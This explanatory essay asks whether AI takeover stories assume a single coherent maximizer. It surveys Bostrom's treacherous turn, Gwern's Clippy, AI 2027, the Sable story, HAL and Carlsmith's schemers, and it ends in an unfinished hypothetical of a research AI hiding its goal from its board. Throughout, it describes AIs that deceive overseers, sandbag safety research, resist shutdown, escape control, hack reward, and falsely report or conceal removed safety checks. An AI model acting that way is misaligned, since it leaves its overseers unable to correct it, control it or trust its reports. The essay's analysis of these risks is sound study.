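# Coherent maximizers and incoherent systems in AI takeover stories

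## What does it mean to call an AI coherent or incoherent?

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. Most accounts of how one might happen, whether by novelists, philosophers or forecasters, center on an AI with one stable goal and enough skill to pursue it in secret for a long time. Such an AI is usually called coherent. Critics reply that real AI systems are incoherent and may remain so, and that their failures will look more like accidents than plots. Both sides use the word "coherent" loosely. It has at least four meanings, and a system can be coherent in one sense while failing badly in another.

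### Takeover, goals and paperclips

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales reserves the word takeover for cases where AI systems themselves seize power. A group of people who used AI to rule everyone else would not count, and neither would a world that had grown too complicated for humans to steer. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, they destroy people's ability to feed and house themselves and build a decent life. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its say in how civilisation develops. Most discussion of takeover focuses on disenfranchisement, which people could in principle suffer while living quite comfortably.

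A goal is harder to define. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a workable definition of a goal as an internal state that steers a system's behaviour towards a particular end, and keeps doing so when something disturbs or redirects the system. This definition does not give engineers a way to find the goals of a given AI. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a user's behalf) that books the wrong flight, prompting its operator to ask what it was trying to do. The paper treats finding a definition precise enough to answer that question by measurement as an open problem.

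Economists have a tidier notion. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers earn their keep when goals compete. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a chess-playing robot that also has to play checkers: before acting it must settle which game to play, and a utility function settles this by putting both games on one scale. Since actions have uncertain results, the agent needs probabilities too. The expected utility of an action *a* is

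EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

which means: for every possible outcome *o*, multiply the chance that *a* leads to it by its utility, and add up the results.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) calls a system "goal-directed" if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A maximizer is the extreme case, because it always picks the action with the highest expected utility under a fixed utility function U. Suppose U counts paperclips. One plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, and another has a one-in-ten chance of yielding a million and otherwise yields none. The second plan yields 100,000 paperclips in expectation, so a maximizer takes it. It would do so even if the plan also ruined the factory's owner, because U counts only paperclips.

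The paperclips come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose programmers had mistakenly given it the single top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Without malice toward anyone, it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also resists every attempt to change its goal. Bostrom thought the reason was elementary: an agent that wants X judges its options by how much X they bring about, and becoming an agent that wants Y would usually bring about less X. He limited this argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, which humans, with their shifting and competing drives, may not have.

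An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a few instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal. Survival is the clearest example. Omohundro's chess robot can't play chess once someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't fear death. Acquiring resources is another, since matter, energy and computing time can be used to make paperclips, play chess or calculate digits of pi. Even a modest-looking goal may not limit the resources an agent would use, because the demand comes almost entirely from maximizing rather than from the goal. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Another check is always worth something to it as long as no other action offers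 higher expected utility.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives an example of how this leads to conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they come into conflict when there is too little energy for both projects. But Grace notes that an agent with an easily satisfied goal, or one that cares only about the near future, may have little interest in controlling everything. Bostrom grants that expansion may not benefit an agent that lacks the technology to expand easily or faces rivals as strong as itself.

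### Four senses of coherence

The paperclip maximizer has consistent preferences, never changes its goal and never works against itself, which is partly why people treat these properties as one.

In the sense closest to economics, a system is coherent if some utility function fits its choices. Omohundro's example of a failure is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. A matching utility function would need U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis), which is impossible. The traveller drives in circles, burning fuel without ever arriving anywhere better. A trader could also use the loop as a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the traveller poorer. A coherent agent in this sense can value anything, but it must be able to compare any two outcomes. A rock can't, so it doesn't qualify, as one reader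 pointed out in reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein.

Coherence can also mean keeping the same goal over time, between testing and real use, and across every running copy of a program. An agent might rank its options consistently on Monday but have a different, equally consistent ranking on Friday. Bostrom suggested that for software able to duplicate itself and switch bodies, the survival of the goal could matter more than the survival of any particular machine. But *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that each copy will usually still protect itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

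Coherence also depends on whether the parts of a single system work toward the same goal. Most people have experienced this failure themselves, by repeatedly making the same resolution and abandoning it within days. Omohundro observed that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. In a recent attempt to make this exact, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats one neural network as a collection of interacting subagents and combines them by logarithmic pooling, roughly a weighted geometric average of their probability distributions. For some collections, no choice of positive weights leaves every subagent strictly better off. A system has goal coherence when it has a lasting goal and its parts do not undermine each other in pursuing it. A long secret plot would seem to need both.

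The remaining sense is statistical. Give a system the same task many times and see whether it does the same thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure on this idea. They split a model's error into two pieces,

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the error of the model's average behaviour and variance is the scatter of separate attempts around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, and a model whose errors come entirely from hopping between options scores 1. The team usually made at least 30 attempts per question. As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, the measure needs a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a software test, so it has less to offer on open-ended goals or hidden ones. A broken program that answers "B" to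 everything would get a perfect 0. After readers objected that the word "incoherence" suggested far more than this, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the measure is separate from how often a model errs and from how consistent it is when it succeeds.

Even an ideal maximizer need not repeat itself. A good poker player bluffs at random, because opponents soon learn to read a predictable bluff.

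### An AI that buys for a firm

Suppose a furniture maker with two plants hands its purchasing to an AI, one copy per plant, with instructions to keep the plants supplied at the lowest cost. Each copy scores every supplier's offer by a formula that combines price, delivery time and expected defects, and accepts the offer with the highest score. Because the scores are numbers, the AI cannot prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it is coherent in the sense of choosing consistently.

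Over the winter, the copy at the northern plant exchanges hundreds of messages with a manager who fears stoppages, and the weight on delivery time in its formula gradually rises until price hardly matters. The southern copy still favors low prices. Each copy ranks its options consistently, but the northern copy's ranking now differs from both the southern copy's and its own earlier one. So the AI has not kept one goal, either over time or across its copies.

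The system's parts also work against each other. In each plant, one component wins discounts by buying timber in bulk, while another, whose job is to hold down storage costs, sells the surplus at a loss. Each component does its job well. This conflict complicates the test for consistent choice, because the result depends on which of the system's choices an auditor examines. An auditor who looked only at the choice of suppliers would find nothing wrong, but one who looked at purchases and resales together would find the firm paying to end up where it began.

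Suppose the southern plant needs 100 boxes of screws, and an engineer runs the same order thirty times. The AI orders 120 boxes every time. Its bias is 20, its variance is zero, and its error is 20² = 400, so its error-incoherence is 0/400 = 0. By this measure, an AI whose goal drifts and whose parts conflict counts as perfectly coherent.

In the reverse case, a rival product keeps the same goal for years, in both plants, and its components cooperate, but it orders 80 boxes half the time and 120 the other half. The average is right, so the bias is zero, the variance is 400 and the error-incoherence is 1. If an update narrows the orders to 99 and 101 boxes, the error falls from 400 to 1, but the error-incoherence is still 1. Error-incoherence also doesn't measure whether the firm would want the product to have the goal it keeps.

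The language models behind current chatbots are coherent in some ways and incoherent in others. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), larger models have more internally consistent preferences, but the personas that models adopt still drift over long conversations and working sessions.

### Simple goals and capable systems

A coherent agent can have a complicated goal, though the paperclip story makes it easy to assume that the goal must be simple. The purchasing formula could have thousands of terms, including entries for the noise of lorries and the foreman's temper, and still produce one number per offer. A buyer who followed it faithfully would be pursuing complicated values coherently. Readers of Sohl-Dickstein's essay suspected that people who judge coherence intuitively are often judging simplicity. One of them remarked that anyone can describe a ball rolling downhill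 as minimizing its potential energy, while a clever system with complex behaviour is harder to describe so neatly and may be just as dangerous. In this reader's view, the worry about AI is that systems will pursue objectives at all, whether or not people find those objectives easy to understand.

Coherence also differs from capability. Sohl-Dickstein's essay put a thermostat, which holds a room at 68 degrees year after year, in the corner of a chart for machines that are unintelligent and extremely coherent. Another reader objected that such a device seems to pursue a goal coherently only in the narrow setting it fits. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat will burn fuel all night. Grace describes a spectrum that runs from this thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that takes every cost-effective opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, even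 buying research and building a mining empire. Grace adds that a single spectrum may be the wrong picture, since judging options consistently and modifying oneself to become more coherent could be quite separate traits. A system can also be capable without being very coherent. One reply to Sohl-Dickstein's essay gave the example of the US Congress, which may rank near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that bind everyone in the country.

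No physical system can be a perfect maximizer because, as Grace points out, the computation is intractable. People disagree about how close AI systems will come as they grow more capable. Omohundro expected them to come very close, since a system able to rewrite itself would look for its own irrationalities and remove them where that was worth the effort. One reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* adds a commercial reason: developers train AI to get things done, and an incoherent system will struggle to compete with a coherent one. According to the hot-mess theory, which Hägele and colleagues set out to test, the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. If that is right, future failures should resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Others accept that AI may stay incoherent but deny that this makes it safe, since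 a powerful incoherent agent can easily destroy a weak coherent one. The parties do not always mean the same thing by coherence, so a finding that persuades some of them may not persuade others.

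## What do well-known takeover stories say the AI wants?

Critics of takeover stories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, object to the picture of an AI that pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Some go further and claim that most of these stories assume a coherent maximizer. Ten well-known works allow a rough test of that claim. They were chosen to include both unified and divided AIs, so they can't show how common each kind is in the genre. But they do show that authors who have the AI act like a maximizer often don't describe it as one.

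According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, fictional AIs that try to take over the world mostly do so as a means to something else, which makes control an instrumental goal. Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, tries to exterminate people because they threaten its goals and attempt to disable it. Writers tend to be specific about the instrumental goal and vague about the final goal it serves.

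### One goal and one plan

The purest maximizer of the ten appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in his argument about the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, then strikes once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Suppose its developers keep it in a closed environment and plan to release it if it proves cooperative. An AI with a goal they would object to will cooperate if it understands their plan, because release serves its goal better than an early rebellion. A friendly AI will cooperate too, so the developers can't tell from good behaviour which of the two they have. The problem gets worse as the AI gets smarter.

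Bostrom leaves the AI's goal open because the argument is supposed to work for almost any goal, as long as the goal lasts. If an AI behaved well for three years so that it could later make paperclips, and then lost interest in paperclips, it would gain nothing from having waited. Bostrom also makes the AI very skilled. It improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy.

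He adds a version that needs no deceit. An AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and at first the best way to do that is to be useful. Once it is clever enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain works better. The AI had nothing to hide before then, because it hadn't yet thought of the electrodes. It is still a maximizer, so it switches methods as soon as it finds a better one.

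In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the AI wants reward. A researcher at a fictional technology company starts a routine experiment and leaves it running overnight. His program, HQU, practises an enormous range of tasks, and separate software scores each attempt. During the night HQU works out that the scoring software runs on computers like its own and so could be tampered with. From then on HQU is a reward seeker, even though it knows that its makers wanted it to do the tasks and not to seize the scoring system.

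HQU gets the idea of a takeover from its training text, which includes an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy that behaves well at first and later turns the world into paperclips. HQU has learned to predict text by playing the part of whoever is speaking, and it notices that Clippy's situation closely resembles its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy. Even a chance that small can sway a maximizer. If seizing the scoring system were worth a billion ordinary rewards, a 0.001% chance of doing so would still be worth 10,000. HQU starts to favour the actions Clippy would take, then treats those actions as evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability climbs to 0.1%. Before morning, it has broken into a badly built website and copied itself out.

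HQU's self-image changes during this, and Gwern calls it Clippy from then on. Its goal stays the same, and it never comes to care about paperclips. After stealing several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency and exploiting a flaw in the Linux operating system, it controls a billion machines. Many of them run small, specialised versions of it, directed by larger ones. These versions differ in size, skill and task, but they agree completely.

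Clippy makes one serious mistake. It can't tell whether its trainers have noticed its escape. If they haven't, hiding for years would give it the best odds, but if they have, someone may be about to delete its only copy. It decides to act quickly, not knowing that the researcher is asleep. Gwern remarks that any rational entity in its position would have made the same choice, so the mistake comes from missing information rather than conflicting motives.

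The story also includes a divided AI, LevAIthan, which a national laboratory has built from many sub-models. The sub-models are each less capable than a person and may communicate only in language that people can read. LevAIthan recognises the danger and tells its overseers to push the "big red button". They decide to rerun the whole analysis to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the laboratory's computer while they wait.

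### Messy goals in an orderly plot

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives its AI much less coherent goals. The forecast scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs each help build the next. OpenBrain lists the rules and principles it wants its models to follow in a document called the Spec. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow area it can't distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty.

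The result, in September 2027, is Agent-4. Its goals are "a complicated mess of different 'drives'", roughly to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. The forecasters say such drives could arise in a model that at first gathers information and resources to be a better assistant. Working out that justification every time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model comes to want the information and resources for their own sake.

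OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, since that happens every day in ordinary research, but the collective does. Much like a company, it resists being shut down because survival helps with everything else it wants, and because groups that neglect survival tend to lose out to groups that don't. Agent-4 also plots as a collective. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec.

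Agent-4 doesn't do this flawlessly. OpenBrain's safety team discovers that adding random noise to its network improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been putting effort into doing them badly. Tools that read the network's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover where they shouldn't appear. The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide what to do.

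From there *AI 2027* has two endings. In the first, the committee continues. Agent-4 works out how its own tangled mind works and rewrites it as something closer to orderly code. The result is Agent-5, which "acts with ruthless efficiency and strategic focus" and whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. About 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory and work almost as one mind. Agent-5 spends months earning the trust of officials, then makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Together they design a successor, Consensus-1, that inherits the goals of both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its factories.

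So Agent-4, a messy AI, builds a tidy one, Agent-5, which takes over. Agent-4 still has a lot of "soul-searching" to do about what it ultimately wants, and Agent-5's job is to secure the world while Agent-4 does this. Earth ends up covered in laboratories and datacenters. Engineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in offices approving of everything they see on their screens, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. It's hard to think of a simple goal that would have produced this outcome.

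In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and locks the memory that the copies share, so the half a million copies must message each other in English. Researchers isolate frozen versions from different weeks and ask each one about its past research. Each comes up with the same easy lie, that the work is too complicated for humans to follow, but they contradict each other when asked about the details. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. Agent-4 has the same drives in both endings, but its copies relied on the shared memory to stay united, and people were able to lock it.

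*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out six possibilities for the goals of Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. Agent-3 might follow the written rules, what the developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might seek reward, or it might pursue things that correlated with reward in training, including broadly useful aims such as knowledge and power. Or it might want something else, perhaps to play a role picked up from science fiction, as in Gwern's story.

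An experiment with a tiny neural network illustrates the fifth possibility. The network learned to find cheese in small mazes, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it towards the corner. It had apparently learned to go to the corner first and look for cheese only once there.

Goals can also combine. In what Kokotajlo calls a weighted compromise, the AI balances several goals in every situation. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some situations and another in the rest. His example of the second is a firm that maximizes profit but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck in front of it. A firm that balanced profit against disaster relief would, for instance, also give some of its profits to relief efforts elsewhere. Three of the scenario's authors estimated how likely each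 possibility was to feature prominently in Agent-3. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because several possibilities could be prominent at once.

| Possibility | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward | 50% | 80% | 50% |
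| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

All three put the if-else compromise at 80% or more. An AI like that fails one test of coherence, because its goal changes from one situation to the next. The scenario's Agent-4 has a more coherent mixture of drives, which it balances against each other while scheming steadily. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the estimates are for Agent-3, and Agent-4 has had far more training. Kokotajlo also thought that some AIs might hold consistent goals only in a normal range of circumstances, and act unpredictably but still very competently outside it.

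The forecasters thought their choice was unlikely to be right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had forced themselves to predict one specific goal. They chose an AI that comes to value instrumental goals for their own sake, and he recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. That is lower than the figures for things correlated with reward, a much broader category. In a discussion of *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum version of the supplement, Kokotajlo wondered whether "goals" was the right word and suggested traits, principles or virtues instead.

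The same gap between motive and conduct appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the book's central story, a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work overnight on hard mathematical problems. Many copies of Sable think in parallel, in a form that people can't read, and arrive at a plan. Sable escapes the company's control, acquires money, computers and human helpers, and spreads a virus that causes cancer. The survivors come to depend on Sable, which eventually builds something far more intelligent, and humanity dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify exactly what Sable wants. They think training produces strange preferences that nobody chose, and that almost any such preferences would be easier to satisfy with humans out of the way.

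In an online debate about the book, one of its defenders argued that Sable starts out as a bundle of impulses, much as people do, rather than as a coherent agent. Two of these impulses come from its training: not to disobey or escape, and to try another approach when one fails. The second can weaken the first, because more resources would help with the problems Sable has been given. Sable can still make decisions when its impulses conflict, just as someone who wants ice cream and also wants to lose weight will either eat the ice cream or leave it. On this reading, Sable notices only later, when it has time to examine itself, that its goals conflict and that it loses something as a result, so it resolves the conflict.

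A critic replied that the argument still relied on coherence, only at a later stage. The defender agreed that coherence matters eventually, but not as the reason the AI first turns against its makers. Someone else doubted that an AI would settle its values in private. They argued that people mostly work out their values under the influence of friends and community, so an AI might absorb some of its supervisors' values and not just look for ways around them. The defender thought this was a fair point about people but doubted that it would apply for long to AIs, which lack the same social instincts.

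Reading Sable as a bundle of conflicting impulses fits what Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere in the book about how AIs acquire their preferences. This reading is less evident in the story's action, because once Sable has a plan, its copies carry it out together and readers see little of the supposed conflict.

### Several AIs at once

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is an early 2026 scenario from the blog of the group behind AI 2027. In it, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when the company tries to shut it down.

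The first deaths in this scenario come from something close to an industrial accident. A hospital network asks Neuro-2, a rival company's AI, to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the program faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that is rarely needed, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Investigators find that it knew of the danger and didn't tell anyone. It wanted the update to look good and wasn't working towards a takeover.

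In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by contrast, Agent-4 has already "crystallized a set of long-term goals" by September 2027, so it no longer has a mess of drives when the plot begins. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance, something like a corporate merger, with the leading Chinese AI. When the American president orders it shut down and the Chinese company also freezes it, it escapes and publishes itself across the internet. More than a dozen governments begin to use it, and so do terrorists and criminals.

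Agent-4's copies are scattered among hosts with opposed interests, but they stay united because Agent-4 has learned to prevent anyone from changing its goals, and a copy will refuse or do bad work if its host asks for something that would harm the plan. The scenario therefore has more AIs than AI 2027 and requires even more unity from each of them.

The story ends with Agent-4 and its Chinese ally negotiating with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to its makers. They offer a settlement because they estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover. Humans keep the Earth, the Chinese AI gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each, with Elara-3 holding its share on behalf of the United States and its allies.

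In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo described to the blogger Scott Alexander a future in which between three and ten companies can train the most powerful models. If training fixes a model's deepest values, all copies of one company's model will share them, and the AIs will naturally divide into factions by company. These factions have no single final goal in common. One might want to keep people happy and give them drugs, while another wants their lives to have meaning and arranges hardships for them. There may also be no moment of rebellion, because people hand the economy over to the AIs piece by piece.

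The copies within each faction hardly disagree, and Kokotajlo compared them to members of an insect colony. He thought this was bad for people, because AIs that all agree don't need markets, elections or minority rights, and factions could make treaties with each other that left humans out. If every copy had somewhat different values, depending on whether it ran a factory or directed traffic, the factions would be smaller and people might be better able to bargain. He wasn't very hopeful about deliberately encouraging this variety, because it would help only if many other assumptions also held.

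### AIs in conflict with themselves

Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) is the classic account of a machine stuck between two motives, though it isn't a takeover story. Asimov's robots must protect humans, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. On Mercury, two engineers send the robot Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool surrounded by danger. They give the order casually, which makes it weak. Speedy is an expensive model, so its builders made its drive for self-protection unusually strong. The danger grows as Speedy approaches the pool, until its urge to retreat cancels its urge to obey. It circles the pool at that distance, babbling as if drunk, while the engineers run out of time. One of them finally walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy rescues him because its duty to protect humans outranks both other motives.

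A utility function could describe Speedy's circling, even though the robot looks incoherent and is no use to anyone. If the function takes the value of obeying and subtracts the danger, the total is highest at the distance where Speedy walks. An AI can have conflicting drives and consistent preferences at once, and still get nothing done.

The conflict is harsher in Asimov's "Liar!". AISafety.info describes a robot that will hurt a person whether it tells the truth or withholds it, so the law against harming humans gives it no way to choose.

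HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), wants to complete its mission. When HAL reports a fault in a component that turns out to be working, two astronauts go where HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. HAL kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation. It refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, but he gets in anyway and disconnects HAL piece by piece. Taken alone, the film fits the pattern of a single-minded machine that removes whoever threatens its mission.

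The sequel, *2010*, presents the murders as the effect of contradictory orders. HAL's basic purpose was to process information accurately and without concealment, but officials ordered it to hide the true aim of the voyage from Bowman and his colleague. It couldn't do both, and the strain produced something like paranoia. Killing the crew would have resolved the conflict by leaving HAL with nobody to deceive. HAL's creator later repairs it and, when the ship is about to be destroyed, removes the contradiction by telling it the truth. HAL then cooperates, although this means its own end.

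In Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), a robot named Socrates contains a small society of minds, each with one purpose. Face, the narrator, craves the attention and esteem of humans. Others want knowledge, safety or growth. Only one can direct the body at a time, so they bid for control with an internal currency and form alliances when they don't have enough to act alone. They spy on each other and sometimes cheat, but they cooperate in deceiving the scientists who study them, because nearly all of them would be better off with more freedom. Each mind is close to being a maximizer, while the robot as a whole behaves more like a coalition government. Unlike Speedy and HAL, Harms's characters manage to carry out long plans despite their conflicts.

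### Failure without a plotter

"What failure looks like" (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, has no central character. In its first half, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than the good it does. As AI systems take over more of the work, society gets better at improving these measures but loses what they were supposed to track. People gradually lose the ability to change course, with no clear date at which they lose control. This can happen without any of the systems wanting control.

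The second half has systems that do seek influence. Christiano worries that training will favour such systems by accident, because seeking influence is a good way to perform well in many situations. They behave well as long as that serves their interests. Then a war or natural disaster strikes, some of them fail or stop cooperating, and the disruption sets off failures in others until people can't recover. Each system may be quite calculating, but they don't have to share a goal or agree on a plan, since the collapse itself gives them their opportunity.

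### How many maximizers are there?

Only Bostrom's AI and Gwern's are coherent maximizers throughout. Agent-5 comes close, but it acts for a predecessor that is still deciding what it wants. Sable may become one, depending on how one reads the story. These works don't support the claim that most takeover stories state a single fixed goal and have the AI maximize it.

The stories better support a weaker claim, that each AI or faction stays united while it is gaining power. This is true in six of the ten: Bostrom's, Gwern's, AI 2027 in its first ending, the Sable story, the 2026 scenario and Kokotajlo's factions. The minds in *Crystal Society* disagree but often manage to act together. AISafety.info cautions against generalizing from fiction, partly because some dangerous failures would make dull entertainment and so seldom get written up. Christiano's slow drift seems a good example of such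 a failure.

Critics therefore have a stronger case against how these AIs behave than against what they want. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they expect messy goals, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, but an AI with messy goals needs some reason to act as a unified agent. AI 2027 supplies a shared memory, pressure on groups to preserve themselves, and an AI able to rewrite its own mind. A defender of the Sable story relies on Sable's examination of itself. Anyone who finds these mechanisms implausible has reason to doubt the plots, even if they agree that the goals would be messy.

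| Work | What the AI wants | Does the goal change? | Do copies or parts agree? | How competent is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Left open | No | Yes, a single agent | Near perfect |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Reward | No, only its self-image | Yes | Very high, with one mistake |
| *AI 2027* | A mix of research, knowledge, influence and survival | Drives shift in training; the successor's goal is simpler | Yes, until people cut their shared memory | High; caught, but wins in one ending |
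| Yudkowsky and Soares, the Sable story | Strange preferences, not specified | Perhaps, as it examines itself | Yes | Very high |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Different goals for each of three AIs | No, once formed | Within each AI | High, but must settle for a share |
| Kokotajlo's factions | Different values for each company's AI | Not by much | Within each faction | High |
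| Asimov, "Runaround" | To obey and to protect itself | No | Its drives cancel out | Stuck |
| *2001* and *2010* | To complete the mission, report truthfully and keep a secret | No, but its orders conflict | No | Kills four, then fails |
| Harms, *Crystal Society* | A different purpose for each inner mind | Not for each mind | They bargain and cheat | High, despite quarrels |
| Christiano, "What failure looks like" | Measurable targets; in the second half, influence | Varies by system | No common plan needed | Good at narrow targets |

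## What does a single stable goal do for the plot, and is it only a convenience?

Takeover stories differ in what the AI wants, but those with a plot mostly follow the same five steps. The AI hides its aim, gets its copies to work together, gathers resources, acts at a moment it chooses, and then uses its victory. A stable goal serves a different purpose at each step, and some steps need it much more than others.

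### The five steps

Hiding an aim takes a lot of coherence. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines AIs that behave well in training to get power later, which he calls schemers. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and what its trainers reward. It has to care about what happens after the current "episode", the period whose results training directly pushes it to care about. It also has to believe that scoring well now will bring it, or other AIs, more power afterwards. So its goal must last, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. It must also behave consistently, because testers can repeat the same temptation many times and a single slip may expose it.

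An AI without a lasting goal may still hide things from people. Carlsmith points out that an AI that cares only about the current episode may pretend to be harmless if people would otherwise shut it down partway through. If episodes are long, this could look much like long-term plotting. AIs can also mislead people without any plan. In the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AI agents frequently reported that they had achieved goals when they hadn't. These false reports mislead a supervisor, but they don't protect any one secret.

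The second step, getting copies to work together, requires every copy to have the same goal. If their goals differ, the copies have to bargain with or monitor each other, and one that dislikes the plan can tell a human. Copies could still act alike without agreeing to. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that AI companies train their systems in similar ways, perhaps starting from very few base models, so the systems may fail in a correlated way. A thousand copies could make the same mistake on the same day without exchanging a message. That would be enough to cause a disaster, but it would not let the copies divide up the work of a conspiracy. In his reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects advanced copies of one model to reason about each other's choices well enough to coordinate almost perfectly.

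Gathering resources needs the least coherence. Money and computers help with nearly any goal, so an AI whose goals shift still has a reason to collect them. Mowshowitz argues that power is especially useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what it ultimately wants. But the AI's parts can't waste everything they gain. The furniture maker's purchasing AI, which bought timber in bulk and sold the surplus at a loss, would have built up its reserves slowly, though even slow accumulation can be dangerous if nobody interrupts it.

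Choosing when to strike is different, because every copy of the AI has to hold back until then. The AI must have the same goal on the day it decides to wait and on the day it acts, and its copies must agree about when the time has come. Suppose 1,000 copies independently estimate the best day to strike, and their estimates form a bell curve centred on day 500 with a standard deviation of 50 days. The earliest estimate will fall, on average, around day 340. If one copy's attack gives the rest away, the copy with the earliest estimate sets the date for all of them, probably too early.

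Carlsmith also describes AIs that don't plan a takeover during training but might attempt one later, because they meet unfamiliar circumstances, gain new options or reflect on their goals. He worries less about these AIs, since they have no reason to manipulate the tests people give them before then.

Many stories end at the AI's victory, so it is easy to overlook the last step, when the AI has to use what it won. Takeover means lasting control, and an AI can hardly use that control if its parts want different things once people are out of the way. A discussion under Nate Soares's post *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making* gives an example. An AI wants to make water, then learns that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or the heavier kind, deuterium. If one part of the AI prefers ordinary hydrogen and another prefers deuterium, it may spend much of its effort undoing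 its own work. One commenter expected such parts to fight until one won, or else to merge around a compromise, since fighting harms both. Even if neither happened and the AI could do little with the world, people wouldn't necessarily get it back.

### One company, told twice

A hypothetical company that breeds yeasts to make protein hands its research to 2,000 copies of one AI. The copies choose the experiments, run the laboratory robots and report each month to a board of five people. Training has left the AI with the goal of growing the research programme without limit, and the board doesn't know this.

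In the first telling, every copy has this goal and keeps it. The AI reasons that the board would retrain it if it found out about the goal, so for two years it does excellent, honest work. It then breeds a yeast that costs a third less than any rival's. Factories need a fresh starter culture every few weeks, and only the AI knows how to keep the cultures healthy. The board thinks this is a good business model. The AI persuades the board to sell to national food reserves, and it rents computers abroad through contractors. By the fourth year, 600 million people depend on the yeast.

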